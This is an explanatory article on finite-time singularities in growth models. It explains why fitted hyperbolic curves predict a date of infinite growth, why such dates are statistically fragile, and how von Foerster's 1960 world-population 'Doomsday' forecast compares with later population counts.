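# Finite-time singularities in fitted growth curves and the dates they predict

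## Why some growth curves reach infinity on a date

A finite-time singularity, also called a pole or a blow-up, is a point in time at which a mathematical model's formula gives an infinite value. Most familiar growth formulas have none. Money at fixed interest, for example, grows without limit, but the balance is finite on any given date. Other formulas steepen so quickly that they pass every finite value before a particular moment, called the critical time and written t_c, which corresponds to a calendar date. Researchers have fitted such curves to world population, economic output, volcanic unrest, stock prices and, more recently, measures of progress in artificial intelligence, and each fit produced a date.

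The date follows from a few lines of calculus, assuming only that the percentage growth rate rises with size in a particular way.

### Three growth laws

Let x be the size of a growing quantity and dx/dt its rate of change. If x grows by the same amount c every year, then dx/dt = c and x follows a straight line. If x grows by a fixed percentage every year, then dx/dt = a·x, as in compound interest and Malthus's model of population. In this case x grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/a years regardless of its size, where ln is the natural logarithm.

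In the third law the percentage rate itself goes up as x goes up. World population is the standard example. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, note that it took more than 1,600 years to double to 600 million, then 123 years to go from one billion to two, and only 47 to go from two billion to four. The simplest equation with this property, which Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, build directly on Malthus's, multiplies his constant rate by a power of x:

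dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero.

The percentage rate is now a·x^ε. Doubling x doubles this rate when ε = 1 but raises it by only about 7% when ε = 0.1.

To solve the equation, bring everything containing x to one side:

x^−(1+ε) dx = a dt.

Integrating from the starting size x₀ at time zero up to size x at time t, and rearranging, gives

1/x^ε = 1/x₀^ε − ε·a·t.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t, and it slopes downwards. It therefore hits zero, and when 1/x^ε is zero, x is infinite. This happens at

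t_c = 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε).

Putting t_c back into the solution turns it into the usual form of a hyperbola:

x = K/(t_c − t)^(1/ε), where K = (ε·a)^(−1/ε).

The exponent 1/ε is usually written as q. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, derive the same blow-up time and remark on the sharp boundary at ε = 0, where the curve is an exponential and stays finite at every date. For any ε above zero, however small, it reaches infinity on a finite date.

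The time to reach infinity is t_c = 1/(ε·g), where g = a·x₀^ε is the initial percentage growth rate. A quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year reaches infinity after 50 years if ε = 1, after 500 years if ε = 0.1, and after 5,000 years if ε = 0.01. As ε approaches 0, the curve approaches an exponential and the date moves infinitely far into the future. The equation contains only a and ε, not a date, and the same equation reaches infinity sooner if it starts from a larger x₀. Johansen and Sornette use the mathematicians' term for this, a "movable" singularity.

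If ε = 1 and x starts out growing at 2% a year, it grows by 25% in the first ten years. An exponential at 2% grows by 22%, and it would take good data to tell the two apart. The hyperbola reaches twice its starting value at year 25, four times at year 37.5 and eight times before year 44. It becomes infinite at year 50, when the exponential is at 2.7 times its starting value.

Growth time, which is one divided by the growth rate, also distinguishes a hyperbola from an exponential. It is constant for an exponential, but for a hyperbola it equals (t_c − t)/q, which falls linearly to zero at t_c. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) uses this to argue that the curve must fail before t_c in the human case, and that real growth should depart from it once the time left is comparable with a human lifespan.

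A positive ε can arise when two ordinary growth processes reinforce each other. Suppose dx/dt = x·y and dy/dt = x·y. If either quantity is held fixed, the other grows exponentially. But if both can grow and they start at the same size, they stay equal, so dx/dt = x² and both reach infinity at the same finite time. Hüsler and Sornette build a more detailed model of this kind with population and technology, and get a singularity from parts that grow at most exponentially on their own.

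### The same date from shrinking doubling times

People who discuss fast growth often talk about doubling times instead of differential equations, and there the singularity is easy to miss. Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

D + D·r + D·r² + … = D/(1 − r).

With a first doubling of 8 months and r = 1/2, the doublings take 8, 4, 2, 1 months and so on, which add up to 16 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so x exceeds every finite number before month 16. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts a 1985 version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computing speed doubles in two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, reaching infinity after four years.

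This is the hyperbola again. Measure time from the start, so that t_c = D/(1 − r). After n doublings the time remaining is t_c·r^n, which means that each doubling multiplies the time remaining by r while it multiplies x by 2. If x is to follow K/(t_c − t)^q, then shrinking the bracket by the factor r has to double the result. That requires (1/r)^q = 2, or

q = ln 2 / ln(1/r).

(Strictly, the rule about doublings only fixes the curve at the end of each one. The hyperbola is the smooth curve through those points, and a curve with a suitably regular wobble between them would obey the rule as well.)

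If each doubling takes half as long as the last, r is 0.5 and q is 1, as in the example above, where the doublings took 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, r is 0.9, q is about 6.6, and the quantity becomes infinite after 10 times the length of the first doubling. If each is 1% shorter, q is about 69 and it takes 100 times the length of the first doubling. Even a modest-sounding claim, such as that every future doubling will take 10% less time than the one before, therefore implies a date on which the quantity is infinite.

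### The blow-up condition

The fixed fraction matters a great deal here. Doubling times can shrink for ever, even towards zero, without any singularity. To see which kinds of growth end on a date and which do not, write the growth law in its general form, dx/dt = f(x). At size x the quantity climbs at speed f(x), so a small further step dx takes a time dx/f(x). Adding up all the steps from x₀ to infinity gives

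t_c = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity and the integral gives its date; otherwise the quantity never becomes infinite. This blow-up condition requires f to grow fast enough with size that the times for all the remaining steps add up to a finite total. León, Peralta and Villa-Morales (2014), in *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation*, trace the condition to W. F. Osgood in 1898.

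Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, explicitly requires f to be positive at every size from x₀ upwards. The equation dx/dt = x²·(1 − x/M), with M very large, shows why this matters. While x is small compared with M, the curve is a nearly perfect hyperbola, but f falls to zero at M, so x levels off there and there is no singularity. The condition in this form also covers only growth that depends on the present size alone. Ichida studies growth that also depends on past sizes, and shows that this memory can cause a blow-up in an equation that would otherwise have none.

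The standard counterexample to the idea that all superexponential growth (growth whose percentage rate keeps rising) must reach infinity on a date is

dx/dt = x·ln x.

The percentage growth rate is ln x, which rises without limit, so x eventually overtakes every exponential. If y = ln x, then dy/dt = y, so y grows exponentially and x = e^y grows double-exponentially. The integral of 1/(x·ln x) is ln(ln x), which goes to infinity, though extremely slowly, so the blow-up condition fails.

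Doubling times show what is going on. Start at x = 2 and choose the unit of time so that the first doubling takes 8 months, as before. The next ones take about 4.7, 3.3 and 2.6 months. Each is shorter than the last, but the ratio between neighbours creeps up from 0.58 to 0.71 to 0.78 and on towards 1, and the sum has no limit. At month 16, when the quantity with halving doubling times is infinite, this one has just finished its third doubling. By month 96 it has reached 2 to the power 4,096, a number of 1,234 digits, and it is still finite. (The law needs a start above 1, as Grosjean and Huillet point out, because below 1 the logarithm is negative and x shrinks.)

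Ord sets out a table of such growth laws, of which these are the most useful rows:

| Growth law f(x) | Shape of x over time | Infinite on a date? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | straight line | no |
| x | exponential | no |
| x·ln x | double exponential | no |
| x·ln x·ln(ln x) | triple exponential | no |
| x·(ln x)² | exponential of 1/(t_c − t) | yes |
| x^1.001 | 1/(t_c − t)^1000 | yes |
| x² | 1/(t_c − t) | yes |
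| e^x | −ln(t_c − t) | yes |

Two of the rows with a singularity do not produce hyperbolas. The law x·(ln x)² produces a curve that grows faster than any hyperbola as it approaches t_c, while e^x produces one that grows more slowly than every hyperbola but still reaches infinity at t_c. Only a narrow range of laws gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, as Ord concedes for equations of this kind. He argues that the range is much wider for AI systems that help to build their successors, where each round of the loop takes some minimum time. A modeller who considers only powers of x will miss this range, because every power law that gives faster-than-exponential growth has a singularity.

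### How the choice of formula fixes the date

The integral for t_c extends to infinite size, but observations can only show how growth depended on size over the sizes reached so far. In practice, the values of f at larger sizes come from the formula. Two growth laws can agree at every observed size even if one reaches infinity next year and the other never does. Ord likewise concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither establish a coming singularity nor rule one out.

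Fitting a hyperbola makes such an assumption. With q = 1, the reciprocal 1/x is a straight line that falls to zero at t_c, so one can estimate t_c by fitting a line to the reciprocals of the data and finding where it reaches zero. If the data rise, the fitted line falls and will always reach zero at some date.

A hyperbolic fit to growing data will give a date for infinity even when the growth isn't hyperbolic. A quantity that doubles every year, with values 1, 2, 4 and 8 at years 0, 1, 2 and 3, grows exponentially and has no singularity. But an ordinary least-squares line through the reciprocals of those values reaches zero at year 3.13, about seven weeks after the last observation. The same method gives year 3.66 for straight-line growth with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both fits are poor, and comparing them with an exponential or a straight line would show this immediately, but the method produces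 a date without that comparison.

The undated blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is unusually open about choosing its formula because it produces a date. It fits hyperbolas to several indicators of AI progress and rejects the exponential because the task calls for a function that reaches infinity at a finite time, and an exponential takes forever. Much better reasons to choose a hyperbola would be a known feedback that makes the growth rate rise with size, or a clearly better fit to the data than rival curves. Even then, small errors in the data can shift the predicted date, t_c, a long way.

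### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a feature of a formula, and the quantity that becomes infinite need not be x itself. Johansen and Sornette give the example dx/dt = x²/(1 − t·x), which has a solution where x is finite (2.718) at time 0.368 and only its slope is infinite. Futurists use the same word for a pivotal moment in the history of technology, often with what Ord calls an "almost mystical undertone".

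A singularity in the equations and an upheaval in human affairs can each occur without the other. An AI system that improved double-exponentially, or along a steep enough exponential, could overturn human affairs with no singularity in the equations. For the reverse case, Ord considers the average time a machine runs between failures. If its failures become rarer and stop altogether on some date, that average goes to infinity on the same date, but the machine has only become perfectly reliable.

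Researchers who fit these curves to numbers of people or sums of money mostly do not expect the quantity to become infinite. Hüsler and Sornette treat t_c as the sign of a regime change, a switch to some other pattern of growth, and say that the formula holds only up to that time. Ord expects the real process to depart from the curve before t_c, at a time the equation cannot determine.

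## How small errors in the data move the predicted date

A curve can fit every reading closely and still put t_c years too early or too late, because t_c lies beyond the data. Suppose x has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 over the past ten years, so 1/x has fallen from 20 to 10. If the exponent q is 1, 1/x falls linearly by 1 a year and reaches zero ten years from now.

### Errors in two readings

Call the earlier reciprocal u₀, today's reciprocal u₁ and the number of years between them T. The line falls by (u₀ − u₁)/T a year and still has u₁ to fall, so the time left until t_c is

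τ = u₁·T/(u₀ − u₁).

If each reading could be wrong by up to 5%, the date is earliest when the earlier reading is 5% too high and the current one is 5% too low, which gives 9.5 × 10/(21 − 9.5) = 8.3 years. Reversing both errors gives the latest date, 10.5 × 10/(19 − 10.5) = 12.4 years.

With only the last two years of data, the reciprocal falls from 12 to 10. The true line and t_c are the same, but the same 5% errors now put the predicted date anywhere from 9.5 × 2/(12.6 − 9.5) = 6.1 years to 10.5 × 2/(11.4 − 10.5) = 23.3 years after the last reading. Errors of 10% can turn the readings into 10.8 and 11, so that the reciprocal appears to rise and the line has no future zero.

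Most of the error in the predicted date comes from the difference u₀ − u₁. Over ten years the difference is 10, and 5% errors change it by at most 1.5. Over two years it is only 2, and the same errors can change it by 1.1.

### A ratio with an uncertain denominator

More readings make the fitted line steadier, but the time left until t_c is still the line's height today divided by its slope. *Ratios*, Franz's (2007) guide to confidence limits, treats finding where a fitted line reaches a chosen value as a standard case of a ratio of two uncertain estimates. Such ratios are unreliable when the denominator might be close to zero. Underestimating the slope by half doubles the estimated time left, while overestimating it by half shortens that time by only a third. Errors in t_c are therefore skewed towards late dates and have heavy tails, so very large errors are much more common than under a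 bell curve. If the denominator follows a bell curve, the ratio has no mean or variance. Franz points out that in the extreme case where the numerator and denominator are both pure noise around zero, the average of many such ratios is no more informative than a single one.

In fits to hyperinflation data, the skew appears as errors grow. Szybisz and Szybisz (2008), in *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes*, fitted a curve with a singularity to Peru's price index for 1969–1990. They then altered each year's inflation figure at random and refitted, thousands of times. With errors of 25%, the estimates of t_c formed roughly a bell curve around early 1991, with a standard deviation of about four and a half months. The spread grew in proportion to the errors up to about 30%. Beyond that it grew sharply, and the estimates developed a tail towards later dates. For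 Germany in the early 1920s, the spread stayed proportional even past 35%. They attributed this to the much larger total rise in prices, as the German data ran closer to the singularity and so defined it better.

The statistician E. C. Fieller developed a method for finding a valid confidence interval for a ratio. Here, the interval includes each date for which a line reaching zero on that date is compatible with the readings. In the two-year example, a line that reaches zero after τ years must have heights today and two years ago in the proportion τ to τ + 2. The readings are 10 today and 12 two years ago, so 10·(τ + 2) − 12·τ should be zero, apart from error. For τ = 20, it is −20. If each reading has a standard deviation of 5%, the standard deviation of this combination is √((22 × 0.5)² + (20 × 0.6)²) = 16.3. The result is therefore 1.2 standard deviations from zero, which is within the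 1.96 limit for a 95% interval, so the interval includes τ = 20. The full interval runs from 5.3 to 45 years. With all ten years of data, it runs from 7.7 to 13.5 years.

For the two-year data, the usual shortcut of taking the best estimate plus or minus two standard errors gives a range of 1.7 to 18.3 years. This range has the right centre, but it includes dates that are too early and leaves out most of the late ones.

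If the standard deviation is 10%, the slope of the two-year line is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero, so its interval includes zero. The interval for t_c then has no upper limit. The data are consistent with every date from 3.4 years onwards, and with flat and rising lines that never reach zero in the future. If the data are noisier still, they exclude nothing, an outcome that *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) calls "completely unbounded".

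An unbounded interval does not mean the method has failed. Franz cites a theorem showing that any method that always gives a bounded interval for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large margin. Reporting a ratio only when its interval is bounded has the same defect. This is a concern for any collection of published dates, because fits that gave no date are less likely to be in it. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025), which fits a related curve to the swelling of an undersea volcano, allows for a fit that gives no date. If the fitted power of (t_c − t) is above 1, it treats this as a sign that no singularity is foreseeable for now.

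### The trade-off between date and exponent

So far q has been fixed at 1. In most applications nobody knows q, and the analyst has to estimate it from the same data. A curve K/(t_c − t)^q that doubles over the past ten years has to satisfy ((τ + 10)/τ)^q = 2, and so

τ = 10/(2^(1/q) − 1).

Each value of q gives a curve through exactly the same two end points, but with a different date:

| Curve | Years until t_c | x five years ago | x three years from now |
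|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0632 | 0.316 |
| q = 1 | 10 | 0.0667 | 0.143 |
| q = 2 | 24.1 | 0.0686 | 0.130 |
| exponential | never | 0.0707 | 0.123 |

At the midpoint, where the gaps between the curves are near their largest, the q = 2 curve is only 3% above the q = 1 curve, and the exponential is 6% above the q = 1 curve. With errors of 5% in the data, a fit can hardly distinguish a singularity in ten years from one in 24 years, or from none. Over the observed range, a later date with a higher exponent gives almost the same curve as an earlier date with a lower exponent.

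Johansen and Sornette had this problem with world population. Direct fits were "highly degenerate", meaning that many different solutions had typical errors within a few percent of each other. When they fixed t_c at 2030, 2040 and 2050, later dates fit recent centuries better and early ones somewhat worse. When they let both the date and the exponent vary, and added a constant to the formula, the best fit had q of about 1.9 and t_c in 2078. An analysis forty years earlier had put t_c in 2026. The data also differed, so the exponent may not account for all of the 52-year difference, but the table shows that a higher q can easily move the date several decades later.

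### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood shows this trade-off. The analyst fixes t_c at one date, refits all the other parameters, records the likelihood of the best fit, and repeats this for the next date. A curve's likelihood measures how probable the observed readings would be if the curve were true. Dividing each date's likelihood by the highest one gives a score between 0 and 1. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, follow a suggestion of the statistician R. A. Fisher and keep every date that scores above 0.05.

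If the example has a third reading of exactly 15 for the reciprocal five years ago, and each reading has a standard deviation of 5%, the hyperbola with q = 1 passes through all three points and scores 1. The best exponential misses them by about 2%, 4% and 2%, or 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 standard deviations. The squares of these, before rounding, add up to 0.92, so the exponential scores e^(−0.92/2) = 0.63. A singularity in 3.3 years scores 0.70, and one in 24.1 years scores 0.89. Although the three readings lie exactly on a hyperbola with a singularity in ten years, the full interval starts a little over three months from now and has no upper end. Reducing the standard deviation to 1% narrows the interval to between about 5 and 25 years from now.

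The profile can have more than one peak. Filimonov and colleagues studied the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, Sornette's model of stock market bubbles, which adds oscillations to a power law. They fitted it to the Shanghai stock index over the 180 days up to its peak on 12 June 2015. The best fit gave a t_c in early July and another gave 18 June, though their sums of squared errors differed by only about 1% (0.0597 and 0.0604). The June date scored 0.64.

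An ordinary profile also ignores the uncertainty in the parameters refitted at each date. Filimonov and colleagues therefore used a modified version that accounts for it. This reversed the order of the two dates, with June now scoring 1 and July 0.91. These scores are too close to justify reporting either date alone as the prediction.

### Why the latest readings matter most

The last column of the table shows that a few more years of data would help distinguish the curves. In three years the exponential will be 14% below the q = 1 hyperbola, and in five years it will be 29% below. More readings from the distant past would help much less, because the curves differ there mainly in how they flatten out, and historical data are often poor.

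Even if q is known, a reading close to t_c determines the date much more precisely than an earlier one. In the example, the reciprocal will be 2 eight years from now, two years before t_c. Errors of 5% in that reading and in the original 20 would put t_c between 1.8 and 2.2 years after the later reading. The range is narrow because a 5% error in a reciprocal of 2 shifts the line by only about five weeks at that point, compared with half a year for a 5% error in a reciprocal of 10.

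Filimonov and colleagues saw the same thing in simulated prices that followed their model exactly, apart from 3% noise. More than 160 days before the true t_c, they could not identify it, partly because they searched only 150 days ahead. By 131 days before, fits to the longer stretches of data had begun to agree, and fits to the shorter stretches came into agreement between 70 and 39 days before. In real market data, fits to different stretches continued to disagree. They think this is probably because the model only approximates how prices move.

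Leaving out the last readings can also bias the date. *Spring-block friction model for landslides* (2024), for example, estimates failure times from partial records of ground movement. The estimated dates are too late, by two to three days for the Vaiont landslide, because the curve is still fairly flat where the record stops.

Waiting for better data may not help. Szybisz and Szybisz note that a power law with a singularity is practically indistinguishable from a double exponential, which has none, until the time left before the singularity is comparable with the interval between readings. They also expect governments and central banks to step in before prices reach infinity. The readings that would best fix t_c therefore come from the period when the real process is most likely to leave the curve, and they may never exist.

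### Choices that move the date

Before fitting anything, an analyst has to make several decisions about which the formula is silent, and each can change t_c.

The predicted date depends partly on where the data start. For the Preonzo landslide, which collapsed on 15 May 2012, *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024) uses two power laws, with an exponent of about 1.88 for the early stage and 0.49 for the final one. A single fit would give a mixture of the two, depending on how much of the early stage it included. In the Shanghai case, windows of up to 160 days put t_c at about the day of the analysis, windows of 180 to 350 days put it mainly 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days ahead, and longer windows gave no stable date.

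The predicted date also depends on whether the fit assumes errors of constant size in x, in log x or in 1/x. For example, the three readings 0.05, 0.0707 and 0.10 lie exactly on an exponential. Fitting a hyperbola with q = 1 to them by least squares puts t_c 10.7 years away when the fit is on x, 10.3 years on log x and 9.7 years on 1/x. Fitting x gives most weight to the large recent values, whereas fitting 1/x gives most weight to the small early ones. The difference of one year is modest, but it arises from only three readings with no noise.

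Adding a constant to the curve moves the predicted date more. If 0.02 of x in the original example is a fixed background, the growing part has risen from 0.03 to 0.08, and with q = 1 it becomes infinite in 6 years. If the constant is −0.05, the growing part has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, and it takes 20 years. At the midpoint, both curves are within 5% of the one without a constant. The date may also depend on whether the curve must pass exactly through the first reading. Szybisz and Szybisz leave its starting height free because they fear that fixing it would bias t_c.

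Even the day of the month a reading refers to affects the predicted date. For the German hyperinflation, an earlier study based on exchange rates put t_c at 18 December 1923, while Szybisz and Szybisz got 5 January 1924 from the price index. They attribute most of the delay to the exchange rates being for the start of each month and the price index for the middle.

Correlated errors affect mainly the width of the interval. Standard formulas treat each reading as fresh evidence, but a stock index that is above its trend today will probably be above it tomorrow. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, imitated the 1987 Hong Kong crash with daily errors of which 94% carried over to the next day. With that much persistence, it takes about 32 daily readings to fix an average as well as one independent reading would. An analyst who ignores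 this will report an interval for t_c that is far too narrow, and may mistake a slow drift in the errors for curvature. (In the bubble model t_c is also a "sloppy" parameter, one that can change a great deal while the fit hardly changes.)

A high R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, doesn't settle any of these questions. Most of the variation in a growing quantity is the growth itself, and any smooth rising curve will capture that. For the logarithms of eleven error-free yearly readings from the q = 1 hyperbola in the example, the true curve has an R-squared of 1, a curve with its singularity 24.1 years away has 0.998, and an exponential, which has no singularity, has 0.991. Errors of 5% in the readings would lower the true curve's R-squared to about 0.95, a much larger drop than the differences between the three curves.

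## World population and the date of 13 November 2026

The best-known date from a hyperbolic fit is Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated in *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science*, that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Their curve ran slightly below the real population for more than thirty years, then rose increasingly far above it.

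### A growth rate that rises with numbers

Von Foerster and his students began with Malthus's equation, in which a population grows at a rate equal to births minus deaths per head. Biologists usually assume that this rate falls as numbers rise, since crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. If the rate falls linearly with population size, the result is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow this curve reasonably well.

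The three authors argued that people differ from other animals because they communicate. In game theory terms, animals that cannot communicate play a game of each against all, in which one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, and with enough communication the whole population behaves like a single player in a two-person game against nature. Every additional person makes that player stronger, so hazards become less dangerous, living conditions improve, and the growth rate rises with population instead of falling.

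Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the per-capita growth rate proportional to a power of the population, so that dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε), with ε = 1/q. Their argument about coalitions supports a positive ε but doesn't determine its size, so they estimated it from the data. They had described the dependence on population as "weak", but the fit put ε at about 1.01, which makes the per-capita growth rate almost directly proportional to population.

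### Twenty-four estimates and one date

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, out of encyclopaedias, almanacs and the publications of the League of Nations and the United Nations. They dropped any that looked like copies of another. (A note at the end of the article adds that the calculations left out 1958.) Least squares then gave three numbers:

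- t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- q = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates deviate from the curve by about 7% (root mean square). Because q is close to 1, K is roughly the population multiplied by the years remaining, and each doubling takes about half the time left. On this curve, the population would double in the 34 years after 1960, again in the next 17, and again in the next 8.

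The exact day was a joke. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that it would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls a day later, on 14 November. Changing its last decimal place by one moves the date by almost four days, and the stated margin of error spans about 4,000 days.

Even that margin is too narrow, because a higher exponent can easily compensate for a later date. Johansen and Sornette's fits with t_c fixed at 2030, 2040 and 2050 had exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, a spread nearly thirty times the stated uncertainty of 0.009 in the 1960 exponent. *End of the world in 2026?*, a tutorial with an interactive version of the model, suggests trying t_c = 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also looks reasonable by eye.

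"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also defends the date by claiming that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and someone in 1960 to within about 10. But these errors are measured from the date that the 1960 fit itself produced. They show that earlier data give roughly the same t_c, which is evidence that past growth was consistent but not that anything would happen in 2026. The errors are also fairly large relative to the time left, at about a quarter of it for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about a seventh for Napoleon and 1960.

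"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" describes its extrapolation as only 4 percent beyond the last observation, which is little reassurance because the percentage is measured in years since the birth of Christ. The fitted curve rises from about 95 million to 2.7 billion people over the whole period of the data, which is fewer than five doublings, and then doubles infinitely many times between 1958 and t_c.

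"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges that the formula must also fail for the distant past. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimated date for the origin of the universe. The paper attributes this failure to the assumption of communication, which loses its meaning in the remote past. It gives no corresponding limit for the future, except that people might choose to stop the growth.

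### Projection or forecast

Demographers distinguish a projection, which shows what follows from stated assumptions, from a forecast, which also claims that those assumptions will hold. A projection can be wrong only if there is a mistake in the calculation.

The 1960 article is both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection, since it makes an infinite population depend on an "if". The article then makes two forecasts. It says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations. The ending is conditional again. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate by about half and bring the average family down to just over two children. Since the article proposes a way to stop the growth,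 it presumably doesn't treat an infinite population as inevitable.

According to TIME (1960), von Foerster did not believe the literal result and was using the equation to draw attention to the general problem of accelerating growth. Others were less sure of this. In 1961 *Science* printed critical letters, some of which called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended their mathematics in earnest. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a historian's account based on von Foerster's papers, describes how von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, learned just before publication that the letter was a joke, and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

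Another reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", appeared in April 1962, according to the bibliography that the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby compiled in *Papers on World Population*. The distinction matters because a later population count below the formula's value would prove the formula wrong as a forecast but not as a projection, since the shortfall would only show that growth had stopped following the old pattern.

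Most later users of the equation took it as a forecast. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited it into the 1980s, usually at face value. A witness from the chemical industry cited it before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963.

### The curve against the counts

The table compares the formula's values with United Nations estimates, both in billions. The last column shows how far each estimate is above or below the formula's value, calculated before rounding.

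| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +8% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | +13% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | +8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | −10% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | −36% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | −70% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | −87% |

(The formula's values are for 1 January and the estimates for the middle of the year. This hardly matters before 2010, and afterwards it makes the formula look slightly better than it was.)

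World population was ahead of the curve for the first three decades. In July 1975, when the world had 13% more people than the formula required, the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, when the lead was about 8%. The two lines crossed around the end of 1993, halfway between the formula's publication and the predicted day. SciTechDaily dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993, whereas Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead in 1994. The curves were so close then that dating the counts a few months differently is enough to explain the disagreement.

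Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who looked back at the article in *Science* in 2026 and found that hyperbolic growth consistently beat conventional projections, which had repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

But beating those projections is weak evidence for a singularity. World population grew by about 1.9% a year on average during the 1950s. An exponential curve that starts from 3.0 billion in 1960 and grows at that rate gives 4.0 billion for 1975, 5.0 billion for 1987 and 6.4 billion for 2000. It is closer to the actual population than the hyperbola in all three years, and it never reaches infinity. The demographers expected growth to slow too soon, so any curve without a slowdown would have compared well with their projections. The predicted date depended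 entirely on the growth rate continuing to rise, and the data up to about 1990 could not show whether it would.

### Why the level agreed after the growth rate had peaked

The population growth rate turned much earlier than the population level. It reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes from an interview with *Popular Science*. Von Foerster's picture therefore stopped being correct around the time it was published, though nobody could have known this then.

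A population's size reflects all its past growth, so it responds slowly when the rate changes. Between 1960 and 1975 the real population grew by about 2.0% a year and the formula's by 1.7%, so the real population's lead over the formula's grew. From 1975 to 1987 the real rate averaged 1.8% and the formula's 2.2%, and the lead began to shrink. From 1987 to 2000 the rates were 1.5% and 3.0%, and the lead disappeared. To anyone who checked only the population's size, the forecast would have looked accurate for about thirty years after the acceleration it was based on had ended. Anyone who checked the growth rate would have had a warning by the late 1970s, when the formula required growth of more than 2% a year and rising while actual growth was slowing.

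The formula sets the growth rate at 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the singularity, so the rate rises without limit. A human population cannot grow arbitrarily fast. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so if each had one child a year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula passes this rate near the end of 2022, four years before the singularity.

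Growth stopped following the curve long before it came near that ceiling. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told Tiroler Tageszeitung that falling mortality, especially among children, caused most of the strong growth of recent centuries. Falling mortality raises the growth rate, but once few children die, mortality can't fall much further, so growth has to stop accelerating even if families stay the same size.

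In fact they became smaller. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere want about two children, and remarks that humanity evidently had the peoplo-stat built in already. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily. That is almost exactly the cut von Foerster and his students asked for, but the growth rate peaked so soon after their article that the article is unlikely to have caused the decline.

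The agreement before 1960 was not necessarily an accident. Ediev thinks it may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge and technology, which help more people survive. Theories that link population to technology start from the same feedback. Such a feedback can be real but operate only while there are deaths to prevent and families remain large.

### A refit with data to 2023

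*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Victor Yakovenko, repeats the fit with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds no single law for the last two thousand years. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then accelerated slowly along a curve with a singularity in 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper curve, which extrapolates to a singularity at t_c = 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

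Modern estimates of early populations undermine the 1960 claim to have found a pattern two millennia old. The curve that Yakovenko fits to these estimates gives about 190 million people in the year 1 and about 340 million in the year 1000, whereas the 1960 formula gives 95 million and 190 million. The formula's close agreement with the data over a hundred generations depended on older, lower estimates of ancient populations. Birchenall makes the related point that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

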